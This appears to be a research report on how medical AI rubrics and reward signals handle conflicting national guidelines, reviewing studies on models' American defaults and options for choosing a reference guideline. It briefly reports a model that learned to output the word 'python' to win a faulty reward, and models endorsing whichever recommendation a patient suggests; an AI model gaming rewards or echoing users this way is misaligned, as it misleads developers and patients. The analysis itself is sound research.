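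One shared criterion is more exposed to guideline conflict. It asks whether an answer is free of factual errors, and a physician might mark another country's threshold as an error. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, count 5,105 answers that two physicians graded on this criterion. The physicians disagreed on 1,258 (24.6%), only slightly above the overall disagreement rate of 22.5%. Guideline conflict therefore doesn't seem to make factual accuracy unusually contentious in HealthBench. But many of these conversations may not involve a disputed guideline, and two physicians from the same country could share an assumption and agree.

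### Checking criteria against a guideline

Kaul and Khurshid also compared rubric criteria directly with guidelines, using HealthBench Professional, a related test with 525 conversations started by medical professionals. They used a model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to search for a passage in a guideline or similar document that supported each of the 1,135 criteria, and they inspected the results.

| Result | Criteria |
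|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The guideline doesn't cover the point | 67 |
| The guideline acknowledges a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion isn't about clinical care | 150 |

Without the 150 non-clinical criteria, guidelines supported 89% of the remaining criteria and contradicted 3%. The researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%, so they claim support for only 86%. Errors at that rate would affect about 30 criteria, more than the 28 contradictions, so the number of contradictions is especially uncertain.

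The results also depend on which guideline the model used for each criterion. The paper refers to "the authoritative guideline" without naming it, and gives the results for individual criteria only in its code repository. One guideline can support a criterion that another contradicts. For example, "recommends a mammogram every year" and "recommends a mammogram every two years" would both count as supported if the model checked the first against the American College of Radiology's advice and the second against the USPSTF's.

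At least one guideline therefore supports each of the 881 criteria, but some may conflict with others. More than 28 criteria probably conflict with at least one current guideline. A better test would compare every criterion with guidelines from at least two countries and count how often the results differ.

The check shows how closely physicians follow guidelines when they write rubrics. Kaul and Khurshid, who argue that medical AI should learn from patients' outcomes, cite studies which found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice. If rubrics follow guidelines more closely than doctors do, they are also likely to reproduce the conflicts between guidelines.

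### Why single verdicts matter more in training

A stable ranking of models matters little to a developer who uses the rubric as a reward. A GRPO update doesn't use a model's average over 79 conversations, but a wrong verdict can change which answers the model learns from. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders that give credit for information an answer doesn't contain, so an incomplete answer can score as high as a complete one, or higher. A criterion from the wrong country can similarly reward the wrong answer, even if the grader applies it perfectly.

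Random grading errors do less harm because they partly cancel out. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and equally variable, the variance of the whole score is the variance for one criterion divided by:

(sum of the points)² ÷ (sum of the squared points)

The American blood pressure rubric for the 52-year-old has criteria worth 7, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 points. Dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares gives 20² ÷ 80 = 5, so the score has one-fifth of the variance of a single criterion.

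If the 52-year-old lives in Leeds, the seven-point criterion for starting medication gives the wrong answer an advantage of 7/20, or 0.35, every time the grader applies it. Because the error is always in the same direction, grading the answer again would not average it out, and a more accurate grader would not correct it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found a similar contrast in a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions used to train a model on mathematics, and the model scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the reward wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to produce the word instead of solving the problem.

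A medical rubric is unlikely to cause such a collapse, because one foreign criterion controls only part of the score. A model trained on it would more likely answer well in general but learn the wrong threshold, which would be harder to notice than a collapse.

Rubrics from the wrong country can also slow learning when they are in the minority. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses yes-or-no rewards using an index called J:

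J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

Learning slows as J falls towards zero, stops at zero and reverses below it. Suppose the disputed advice alone decides the reward, and 30% of the rubrics are American and 70% British. For a British patient, the American rubrics accept the wrong advice and reject the right advice, so both error rates are 0.3 and J is +0.4. The model would still learn the British advice, but more slowly than it would from British rubrics alone.

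The most useful figure for a developer would be how often changing the country changes which answer to a prompt scores highest, but Hisada and colleagues do not report it. The 17.7% could overstate or understate the effect on training, because a criterion that every answer fails does not affect their order, while a single changed verdict can reverse the order of two answers with close scores. The researchers could calculate the missing figure from the 54 answers they graded under both rubrics for each of the 44 unchanged conversations.

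## Whose guidelines do models follow by default?

Language models tend to give American medical advice, even when the question says the patient lives elsewhere. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, tested seven Gemini models on cases where American and international recommendations differ. The models gave the right advice for the region 11.1 percentage points more often when the patient was in the United States.

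This default can limit what a model learns from a rubric reward, and it can also get into the rubrics that models draft.

### How the Google study built its cases

The cases are the 731 scenarios based on differences between the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the differences, with instructions to ignore those in spelling, units and drug names, such as acetaminophen and paracetamol. Under a separate prompt, the same model checked each difference against both texts and kept it only if it classified it as real and clinically meaningful, with a confidence of at least 4 out of 5.

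One of the resulting patients is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5% on QRISK3. The American edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, including her. The international edition follows NICE here and routinely recommends statins only when the risk is 10% or more, so she would not normally get one.

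Each case has two versions, one with the patient in the United States and one with the patient in another country, such as the United Kingdom. The prompt includes the patient's country. The reference answer for each version gives the recommended action and the alternative to avoid.

Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers on a four-point scale:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Matches the recommendation, or is an acceptable alternative | Chooses an equivalent drug from the same class |
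| 3 | Not ideal, but safe | Leaves out routine monitoring |
| 2 | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | Leaves out the first-choice treatment |
| 1 | Dangerous | Gives an unsafe dose or misses an emergency |

Adherence is the share of answers that score 4. Each model answered every case five times.

### What search and the right guideline changed

The table shows average adherence across the seven models. The percentages in the last row and the changes between rows come from the study, and the other figures are calculated from them.

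| What the model received | US cases | International cases | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the country | 69% | 58% | 11.1 |
| The same, plus web search results | 69% | 62% | 6.5 |
| The same, plus the matching edition | 82% | 77% | 5.4 |

Web search raised adherence by 4.2 points on international cases and lowered it by 0.4 points on American ones. Supplying the matching region's edition raised adherence on international cases by 18.9 points. The wrong region's edition lowered adherence below its starting level on both American and international cases. The models must already have known some international guidance, because the American text made their answers to international cases worse.

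Some answers included local details but followed another country's guidelines. For a British patient, a model might mention NHS services and the emergency number 999 but apply American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. A rubric that gave points for the local details could reward this answer, and a physician reading it quickly might not notice the problem.

The 5.4-point gap that remained with the matching edition is harder to explain, since the models were given the right text. The international cases may be more difficult, or the models may default to American advice when they can't find the relevant rule in a long document. The second explanation fits slightly better, because the gap largely closed in most of the five Flash models, which are more capable than the two Flash Lite models.

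### What the 11 points do and don't measure

The study's international edition blends guidelines from several countries, including the United States, so the study doesn't compare the United States with any single country. Only some of that edition's topics rest mainly on British and European sources. A case set in Britain could therefore have a reference answer that differs from NICE's advice, and a model that followed NICE would lose marks. Both editions mainly reflect care in rich countries, so the results provide little evidence about places with fewer tests and drugs.

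The 11.1-point gap applies only to questions where the two editions differ. Across all medical questions it would probably be much smaller, because the editions agree on most of them.

Gemini models also wrote, checked, answered and graded the cases. Physicians' ratings matched the grader's exactly on 89% of 200 American cases, but nobody checked the grader this way on the regional cases. The researchers did not test larger Gemini models or other companies' models.

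### An old American answer can look British

The same study included 630 cases based on recent changes to the American edition. Without search or a guideline, the models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and providing the updated edition added 15.0.

One of these cases is a 57-year-old man with a blood pressure of 130–139/80–89 and a ten-year risk of 8.4% on the PREVENT calculator. Before 2025, American guidance recommended only lifestyle change for him, because his risk was below 10%. The threshold is now 7.5%, so the guidance recommends starting a drug as well.

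NICE would not recommend a drug at this patient's blood pressure, so advising lifestyle change alone is correct in Britain, although it is out of date in the United States. If a model gives this advice to a British patient, researchers cannot tell whether it learned NICE's guideline or only an old American one. To measure a national default, they need cases where the local advice differs from both the current and the previous American guidelines.

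### Agreement with the American screening panel

Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 28 models on preventive care in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three models tested in both years. Average agreement with the USPSTF rose from 55% to 68%. The best model agreed on 67% of questions in 2025 (a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 88% in 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8). The scores of the three models tested in both years barely changed, so the improvement came from newer models rather than a difference in the test.

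Agreement depended heavily on the panel's grade:

| USPSTF grade | Recommendations | Agreement in 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I (insufficient evidence) | 58 | 28% | 41% |

By these figures, I statements account for about three-quarters of the mismatches in 2026, so the models were much better at repeating the panel's advice than at saying the evidence was too weak to support any.

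The mismatches occurred mainly because the models avoided a definite recommendation. In a separate analysis of how often they did this, a grader classified 98% of the 2025 answers and 85% of the 2026 answers as hedging or as encouraging the user to seek more information. That category is broad, and many of the answers in it still matched the panel's advice. But cautious answers tend to be the same whatever the grade, and this helps explain why agreement was highest for grade C, which leaves the decision to the patient and doctor.

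The question's wording caused some of the caution. The simulated users asked for "non-binding, hypothetical advice". When the researchers removed that phrase in 2026, the share of hedged answers fell from 85% to 51%, but the highest agreement rate of any model stayed at 88%.

Models had also learned more about the guidelines than their advice reflected. GPT-5.5 matched the panel on 81% of topics when it gave advice, but on 94% when the researchers asked for a USPSTF letter grade instead. Low agreement in ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a guideline.

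High agreement is also weak evidence of an American default, because other countries' bodies give much of the same advice. The study did not compare the answers with their advice. One published answer hints at an American default. Asked about syphilis screening in pregnancy, Claude Opus 4.8 cited the USPSTF's grade A and mentioned only in general terms that health organisations elsewhere agree. A better test would ask about topics on which countries disagree, such as mammograms at age 46, without naming a country.

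### Models built outside the United States

French and Chinese models, like Google's, default to American guidelines, at least in neuroradiology (imaging of the brain and spine). In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi and colleagues (2026) found that the models agreed with American guidelines in most scenarios that did not specify which guidelines to follow. The models also failed to follow other guidelines when the researchers explicitly told them to.

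Supplying the full text of the target guideline restored accuracy to above 90%, according to a summary by OC Academy. The remedy in the Google study was similar. So naming a guideline in a prompt may not be enough if the model hasn't learned its contents well.

Requiring several models to agree on each criterion, as ConRub-Med does, may therefore do little to stop a rubric from defaulting to American guidelines, even if the models come from different countries.

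A much larger test covers guidelines from nine countries or regions and two international bodies. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each one, a model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies the recommendation. The benchmark, called CPGBench, uses these conversations to test three abilities:

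| Task | Lowest of eight models | Highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the recommendation in the full conversation | 71% | 90% |
| Name the guideline it came from | 4% | 30% |
| Give the recommendation when the conversation stops just before the clinician does | 22% | 63% |

Most models named guidelines from Britain, the United States and WHO more accurately than those from other sources. GPT-5 was the most accurate overall, but DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, all Chinese, did better on guidelines from mainland China. Four of the eight models could not name any of the guidelines from a small European society for digestive disorders.

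The strong results for Britain suggest that unfamiliarity with other guidelines doesn't fully explain why models default to American ones. A model may recognise a NICE guideline when a clinician applies it, but still give American advice when the choice of guideline is left open. The eight models date from April 2024 to August 2025, and newer ones may do better.

CPGBench is less useful for measuring whose advice models prefer. It marks each answer against the guideline that the conversation was based on, so advice that is correct in another country can count as a failure. A pass also doesn't prove that the model had learned the guideline. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed recommendations published after its release. Some of the recommendations repeated older advice, some required little more than empathy, and in one case the grader accepted a vague mention of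 immunotherapy as a match for a specific drug.

### Models often accept both sides

A model's default is what it recommends when nobody has suggested an answer. Patients often already have a recommendation in mind, and a model may simply agree with it.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* with a benchmark called ConflictMedQA. They took 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes and wrote an incompatible version of each, for example by changing a diagnostic threshold or replacing one drug with another. They used a model to turn each original and altered recommendation into 11 patient scenarios, 4,290 in all. They then asked seven models to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

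GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Among pairs in which a model endorsed at least one version, the most consistent model, Ministral-8B, endorsed both in 34%. When the two versions recommended different treatments, the seven models endorsed both in an average of 53% of such pairs.

Every conflict in Wu and colleagues' benchmark is meant to represent a guideline changing over time, and the researchers made up the "outdated" versions. None is between two guideline bodies, although Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of conflicts in clinical guidelines. Models might handle real conflicts better, since their training data may include both guidelines and the arguments between them, or worse, because neither side is simply wrong.

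If the result carries over, a patient's wording could affect the answer as much as the model's default does. If a person in Leeds wrote that a friend in Chicago had started medication at 134/84, the model might say that this was sensible, but it might advise waiting if the person mentioned NICE's threshold instead.

The models in that study are old, but newer ones also miss conflicts. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on guidelines for patients with several illnesses, where advice for one illness can conflict with advice for another. The models had the relevant texts but found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. These conflicts were not between different countries' guidelines, but a model that misses a contradiction between two documents it has been given is unlikely to warn a patient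 about one it has to recall from memory.

*ARCagent* (2026) describes a real disagreement about graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity for people with chronic fatigue syndrome. NICE has advised against it since 2021. Without access to documents, Grok 4.20 described the therapy as an established approach and did not mention that guidelines disagree. A system that could retrieve the documents cited NICE and pointed out a conflict with a report from IQWiG, a German institute that evaluates treatments. NICE recommended the therapy before 2021, so Grok may have been repeating old British advice rather than another country's.

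### What causes the American default

The gap in the Google study was widest when the models had no access to search, so search results did not cause it. But search may do little to correct a model's default. The system used only the top two results for each query, and the researchers found that a single round of searching could miss recent changes or return competing American pages. On international cases, search helped less than a quarter as much as the matching edition did.

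Training text is a more likely cause. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on more American medical text than any other kind, and the neuroradiology findings support this. Developers in France and China have no obvious reason to prefer American guidelines, but their models probably learned from much of the same online text. The Chinese models' success with mainland Chinese guidelines is also consistent with this explanation, since they may have been trained on more Chinese medical writing.

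Rubric writers could also contribute. None of these studies rules that out, because all of them tested finished models, which had already been through initial training on text and later training on feedback. French and Chinese models share the default, but this doesn't settle the question, because their developers may have used public American rubrics or trained on answers from American models.

ConflictMedQA offers some indirect evidence that feedback can change which recommendation a model accepts. Wu and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of answers, marking the one that endorsed the current recommendation as better. They also tried giving the models the current recommendations to read. For Llama-3-8B, the share of pairs in which it endorsed both versions changed as follows:

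| Method | Endorsed both versions |
|---|---|
| No change | 45% |
| Current recommendations supplied | 70% |
| Trained on pairs | 43% |
| Both | 26% |

Giving this model the right text made it less consistent unless the researchers had also trained it to prefer the current advice. The training method cannot check which version is medically correct, so reversing the labels would presumably have taught the models the altered advice. Rubrics that consistently favour American guidelines could have a similar effect.

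A developer could separate the two causes by testing one model on the Google cases before and after reinforcement learning. A gap before reinforcement learning would suggest that the training text contributed, and any widening afterwards that the rubrics or other feedback did. BMJ's licence prevents Google from releasing the cases, but other researchers could build similar ones with the published prompts and guidelines they are free to use.

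### Whether a local rubric could correct it

Training with a British rubric can teach a model British advice only if at least one of the model's sampled answers contains it. The Gemini models' average adherence on international cases was 58%. If each answer had a 58% chance of containing the local advice on every case, a GRPO group of eight would include at least one such answer to reward about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.42^8).

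But the same average could mean that the models always give the right advice on 58% of cases and never on the other 42%. The rubric would then have no effect on the cases that need correcting, and the developer would have to supply the guideline or an example answer during training. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Bergamaschi and colleagues could estimate it from the five answers they collected for each case, but they report only the averages.

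## Which guideline should the reward follow?

A developer who wants to stop a model from defaulting to American guidelines has to decide what the reward should favour instead. The reward could follow the guideline of the user's country, the guidance of an international body such as WHO, the guideline with the strongest evidence, or the judgement of the physician who writes the rubric. It could also ignore guidelines and reward advice according to patient outcomes.

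### The guideline of the user's country

Advice is most useful if the patient can act on it. A national guideline reflects the drugs that local pharmacies stock, the tests that clinics can run and the follow-up that doctors can offer. If a model tells a person in Leeds to start medication at 134/84, that person still has to persuade a GP who follows NICE to prescribe it. *ClinConsensus* takes the national approach for China and notes that HealthBench has no China-specific guideline coverage. Hisada and colleagues took the same approach for Japan.

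Legal standards support this approach less than they seem to. Kaul and Khurshid explain that guidelines do not legally bind American doctors. Following one can help a doctor defend against a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. Kaul and Khurshid warn that a model that reasons from guidelines may therefore give answers that are defensible but not accurate.

The most common practical problem is that patients often don't say where they live. A rubric can reward the model for asking, but the patient then has to send another message.

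Choosing a guideline is harder for travellers, because "the user's country" can mean their home country or the one they are visiting. An English tourist with chest pain in Tokyo needs the Japanese emergency number. If the same tourist asks about a blood pressure of 134/84, the better reference is the guideline used by the doctor at home who will monitor it. A criterion could therefore be based on the country where the patient will receive the care in question, which may differ from both nationality and current location.

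Some countries have no current guideline on a subject (Canada has none on breast screening), and others, such as the United States, have several. In either case, a developer needs a second rule, such as using the WHO guideline where there is no national one.

A national guideline may also reflect what the national health service can afford. A patient who can pay privately may only want to know whether a treatment would help, so the rubric needs separate criteria for what the local service offers and what is likely to benefit the patient.

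### When a country's official body is in dispute

The national rule depends on doctors trusting the body that issues their country's official advice. In the United States, two such bodies are now in dispute.

The reward could follow the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF). In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed the health secretary's authority over the panel and left in place free coverage of the services it grades A or B. The health department cancelled the panel's July 2025 meeting, and a government shutdown prevented the one in November, according to Reuters. Many doctors are worried because the eight members Health Secretary Kennedy appointed in September 2026 include specialists instead of experts in prevention and general medicine (Stein, 2026, *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members*).

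The change matters because the panel advises on healthy people, while specialists mostly see people who are ill or at high risk. AcademyHealth lists cardiologists, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist among the new members. It lists a specialist in blood diseases and cancer as chair. All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, according to documents obtained by the news outlet STAT. The department previously asked candidates to sell investments that caused a conflict.

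AcademyHealth nevertheless thought that the panel's members asked rigorous questions at the November 2026 meeting. They considered three recommendations drafted by the previous panel, on cervical cancer, alcohol and perinatal depression. The disputed edits to the cervical cancer text included removing references to race and ethnicity. On the second day, the agency that supports the panel invited three experts to argue for more screening. All three disclosed advisory roles with drug companies, and no systematic review accompanied their talks.

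None of this is a reason to discard the panel's 2024 advice on mammograms. A developer could keep using older recommendations and examine new ones more closely, but only if each criterion records its source's date. The grades could also change meaning. Members proposed a working group on cost-effectiveness, and if cost began to affect the grades, a B from 2027 would not mean the same as a B from 2024.

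The other dispute is over childhood vaccines. Before 2025, an expert committee called ACIP reviewed each new vaccine for a year or two, then advised the CDC. Its advice helped determine who could get the vaccine and whether insurance would pay, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.*

In January 2026 the CDC changed the childhood vaccine schedule to resemble Denmark's, which has fewer vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for children's doctors, sued along with other groups. A federal court blocked the change in March, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The government has appealed.

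President Trump then signed an executive order on 10 August calling for new childhood vaccine recommendations, as Gelinas (2026) reports in *Local pediatrician*. The order recommends fewer vaccines for most children and recommends that parents and doctors space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) says in *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) that it publishes its own schedule, based on continuing review of the latest data. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some are writing their own.

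A rubric writer told to "follow American guidance" on vaccines could therefore choose the CDC schedule from before January, the version the court blocked, the president's order or the AAP schedule. The right answer may also come to vary by state. A group of states is challenging the cuts in a California court, partly because they may have to adjust their own laws, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

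The AAP's schedule is the better medical reference if guidelines are judged by how they were made. The CDC's January change bypassed the usual scientific review, according to Techdirt, which also reports a Danish official's objection that the United States and Denmark are too different. Denmark has universal free health care and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases its schedule leaves out. But parents also need to know whether insurance will pay, and federal recommendations can affect that. A rubric can use separate criteria for medical advice and insurance coverage.

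Judging guidelines by how they were made has its own drawback, because the developer has to do the judging. A developer that stops using a government's advice will look partisan to that government's supporters, even if it applies the same test to every country.

### An international body

If every rubric followed WHO guidelines, rubrics for the same question would rarely contradict each other, and no single government could change the advice. Patients in countries without a strong guideline body would also get a reference meant for them.

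The rule works well for the 52-year-old, because the model would recommend healthy living and no medication wherever the patient lived. An American would get advice that conflicts with their doctor's guideline but is at least as well supported by trials.

WHO's advice often varies with local conditions, however, so the model would still need to know where the patient lives. In its 2014 position paper on mammography, WHO supports organised screening at ages 40 to 49 only in well-resourced countries, and only alongside rigorous research and evaluation. It advises against such programmes in countries with limited resources. The paper is meant for governments planning screening programmes, so it doesn't directly address whether a woman of 46 should have a mammogram. WHO's advice on sore throats depends on the local risk of rheumatic fever.

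WHO also offers no guidance on many questions that patients in rich countries ask, such as which of two expensive new drugs to try. Choosing another international body's guidelines brings back the disagreement. The European Commission's initiative suggests mammograms from age 45, and the ESC lets a doctor and a low-risk patient discuss medication for blood pressure below 140/90.

No prominent proposal uses WHO guidelines as the only reference for a medical reward. They make more sense as a fallback for countries without a usable national guideline.

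### The guideline with the strongest evidence

Mutisya and colleagues propose basing rewards on evidence instead of on expert opinion or nationality. Their plan has three main parts:

- Each criterion links to a guideline under version control, a system that records every change, so a developer can find the criteria that need updating.
- The score gives more weight to criteria with better evidence, using GRADE ratings and systematic reviews.
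- "Contextual override logic" changes the result where local conditions require it.

They also want to add feedback from patients' outcomes when it becomes available. They present this as a roadmap, with particular attention to African countries, where data and clinics are scarce. HealthBench covers few of the tropical diseases common there.

The links would be valuable under any of the five approaches.

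The weighting is more doubtful. Suppose a rubric multiplies a criterion's points by 1 for high certainty, 0.75 for moderate, 0.5 for low and 0.25 for very low (these weights are invented). On mammograms for women in their forties, the USPSTF rated its certainty as moderate and the Canadian panel rated its own as very low. Two six-point criteria would then be worth:

| Source of the rating | "Recommends a mammogram now" (USPSTF) | "Does not recommend routine screening" (Canadian draft) |
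|---|---|---|
| Each panel's own rating | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| One reviewer who rates the shared evidence as low | 3 | 3 |

Under the panels' own evidence ratings, the American advice scores three points higher, largely because the panels used different rating systems. If one reviewer rates the evidence for both recommendations, the two criteria earn equal points, and the reward no longer trains the model to give one recommendation over the other.

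A tie is the correct result where panels share the evidence but weigh harms differently, as in the earlier example of the blood thinner.

Weighting criteria by certainty can also undervalue important advice. WHO's strong recommendation to treat suspected strep in high-risk children when no test is available is based on evidence of very low certainty. Under these weights, a seven-point criterion for that advice would shrink to 1.75 points, and a model could score well even if its answer left a child at risk of heart damage. Rubric writers could restore the points by adding an override for high-risk places.

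A developer could instead weight criteria by the strength of the recommendation, and this criterion would keep its seven points. But where panels disagree about values, the developer would be adopting one panel's values.

*GAPS* comes closest to a working version of this approach. A model turns each question into a structured query about the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It then searches a fixed collection of evidence, reviews the results in the style of GRADE and writes criteria with citations. The published sample has 92 questions on lung cancer and 1,691 criteria, which label the contents of a good answer as must-have, should-have or nice-to-have.

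The collection is built around a guideline from the NCCN, a network of American cancer centres, although the researchers come mainly from a Beijing hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group. A search for the best evidence can therefore still begin with choosing one country's guideline. Models did worst on the benchmark's questions where the evidence is sparse or conflicting. GPT-5 scored 0.45 on these, compared with 0.72 on factual recall.

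### The rubric writer's own practice

If a developer sets no rule, the reward follows whatever the rubric writer considers good care. HealthBench largely works this way. *Medmarks* summarises HealthBench's accuracy standard as factual correctness and alignment with medical consensus, which does not specify whose consensus counts when countries disagree.

The argument for this approach is that experienced doctors notice things that guidelines leave out. Kaul and Khurshid are arguing for something else, but they provide some of the best support with the case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, a heart drug, but she was taking furosemide for it, and the furosemide worsened her low potassium. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that cites guidelines,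 recommended more furosemide.

But one good doctor's decision doesn't show that doctors are reliable in general, and agreement between them doesn't either. HealthBench's developers found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 answers that GPT-4.1 and two physicians had checked for factual errors. All three gave the same verdict on 66.2%. With no independent record of the truth, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be 66.2% if it was wrong every time anyone disagreed, or 100% if it was always right. (Even this range assumes that unanimous verdicts are correct.)

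Physicians may also write criteria that differ from their own practice. Most of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional match a guideline or similar document, although doctors follow guidelines much less closely at work. Kaul and Khurshid cite a study suggesting that doctors may follow them even less when treating their own relatives. A rubric can therefore follow the guideline of the writer's country rather than the writer's own practice.

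Recruiting rubric writers from the patient's country would solve part of the problem, and asking them to cite a source or explain why they departed from it would solve more. The developer would then be following the national guideline, with a doctor's judgement for cases it doesn't cover.

### Patient outcomes instead of guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should learn from what happens to patients after treatment. Guidelines simplify, go out of date and rarely cover unusual patients. A model trained to match them can at best repeat what experts already think, but Kaul and Khurshid want AI to help write guidelines. They propose training models on long-term patient records and testing whether the models can predict the results of past randomised trials.

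Of 789 studies that tested language models on treatment planning, 702 (89%) used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. In the wider set of 4,609 clinical studies, only 16 offered a reusable test of treatment based on real outcomes.

The main difficulty is that one patient's outcome is very weak evidence of whether the advice was good. In the earlier illustrative estimate for low-risk people, 40 in 1,000 have a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years without a drug, and 34 do with one. If a model earned 1 point when the patient had no such event and 0 otherwise, recommending the drug would earn an average of 0.966 and holding off would earn 0.960. The developer would also have to wait ten years for the results.

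The number of people needed to detect that difference reliably is:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two event rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 0.040 and 0.034, the result is about 15,500 people in each group, or 31,000 altogether, followed for ten years.

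Existing records would avoid the wait, but doctors don't prescribe at random. People who take a drug at a blood pressure of 134/84 may worry more about their health, exercise more or have a family history that the record omits. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that most medical databases are not ready for large-scale training. American law requires records to share a format, but two hospitals can still use the same entry to mean different things. Kaul and Khurshid recommend a gradual shift over several years, and suggest protecting privacy by learning about treatment effects from groups of patients.

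In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to turn records into a reward. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of admissions to an American hospital, and split each patient's record at a point during the stay. A model with access to the whole record wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric based on what happened after the split. The model being trained received only the part before the split, and its answer was rewarded using the rubric.

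This reward is closer to a hospital's usual practice than to patient outcomes, although the researchers call it outcome-grounded. Its clinical criteria largely follow what the care team did next, and the researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. A model trained on the remaining cases can learn what doctors did for patients who recovered, but not whether another treatment would have worked better or whether those patients would have recovered anyway.

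The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on the researchers' own test, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning raised the score only from 75.3% to 78.0%, and combining the trained model with the original one added the rest. The finished model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and the extra length probably helped it meet more of the completeness criteria.

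Even with perfect outcome data, people would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one death from breast cancer. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people must judge matters such as ethics and empathy, and this trade-off is similar.

Outcomes are more useful for checking the facts in an answer. Whichever guideline the rest of the rubric follows, a criterion could reward telling the 52-year-old that no trial has shown that treating people like them reduces heart attacks or strokes.

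### The two patients under all five approaches

The 52-year-old has already tried six months of lifestyle change, and the 46-year-old hasn't said where she lives.

| Reward follows | Blood pressure of 134/84 at age 52 | "Do I need a mammogram?" at age 46 |
|---|---|---|
| User's country | United States: start a drug. Britain: no drug | United States: depends on the body. England: no routine invitation until 50–53, which does not settle what is best for her |
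| WHO | No drug | Advice for governments only, and it depends on the country's resources |
| Strongest evidence, using each body's own ratings | Start a drug | Have one now, then every two years |
| Strongest evidence, using one independent review | Probably wait | No clear winner; explain the benefits and harms |
| Rubric writer's practice | Chicago: probably start a drug. Leeds: probably wait | A radiologist would probably recommend one every year; a general physician might leave it to her |
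| Patient outcomes | Unknown without a very large trial | An estimated 1.3 fewer deaths and 500 more false positives per 1,000 women who start at 40 instead of 50; the choice is hers |

The American drug recommendation ranks higher on the bodies' own ratings because NICE has no rated recommendation for a blood pressure of 134/84. A system that compares only rated recommendations will tend to favour treatment over waiting, because panels write more recommendations for taking action than for holding off.

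For the blood pressure patient, WHO's advice, British guidance and an independent review of the trials all favour waiting. If a developer had to choose one answer without knowing where the patient lives, waiting would be a reasonable choice. The 46-year-old's question has no such default, because the answer depends on how she feels about false alarms as well as where she lives.

### What developers disclose

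No major developer appears to have published a rule for choosing between conflicting guidelines in its training rewards. Developers' papers on testing models with medical questions are more informative, but a company may train its models differently from how it tests them.

Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google come closest to following the guidelines of the user's country. They graded each regional case against advice from the matching edition of BMJ Best Practice. In their published prompts, they also ask a model to write separate yes-or-no criteria for whether the answer chooses the right first treatment, orders the necessary tests, and covers warning signs and follow-up. A reviewer can check these criteria against the BMJ advice.

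OpenAI's HealthBench relies on its physicians and on medical consensus. Ant Group's researchers started from an American cancer guideline. Nagar's ASUS-led team rewarded agreement with a hospital's staff.

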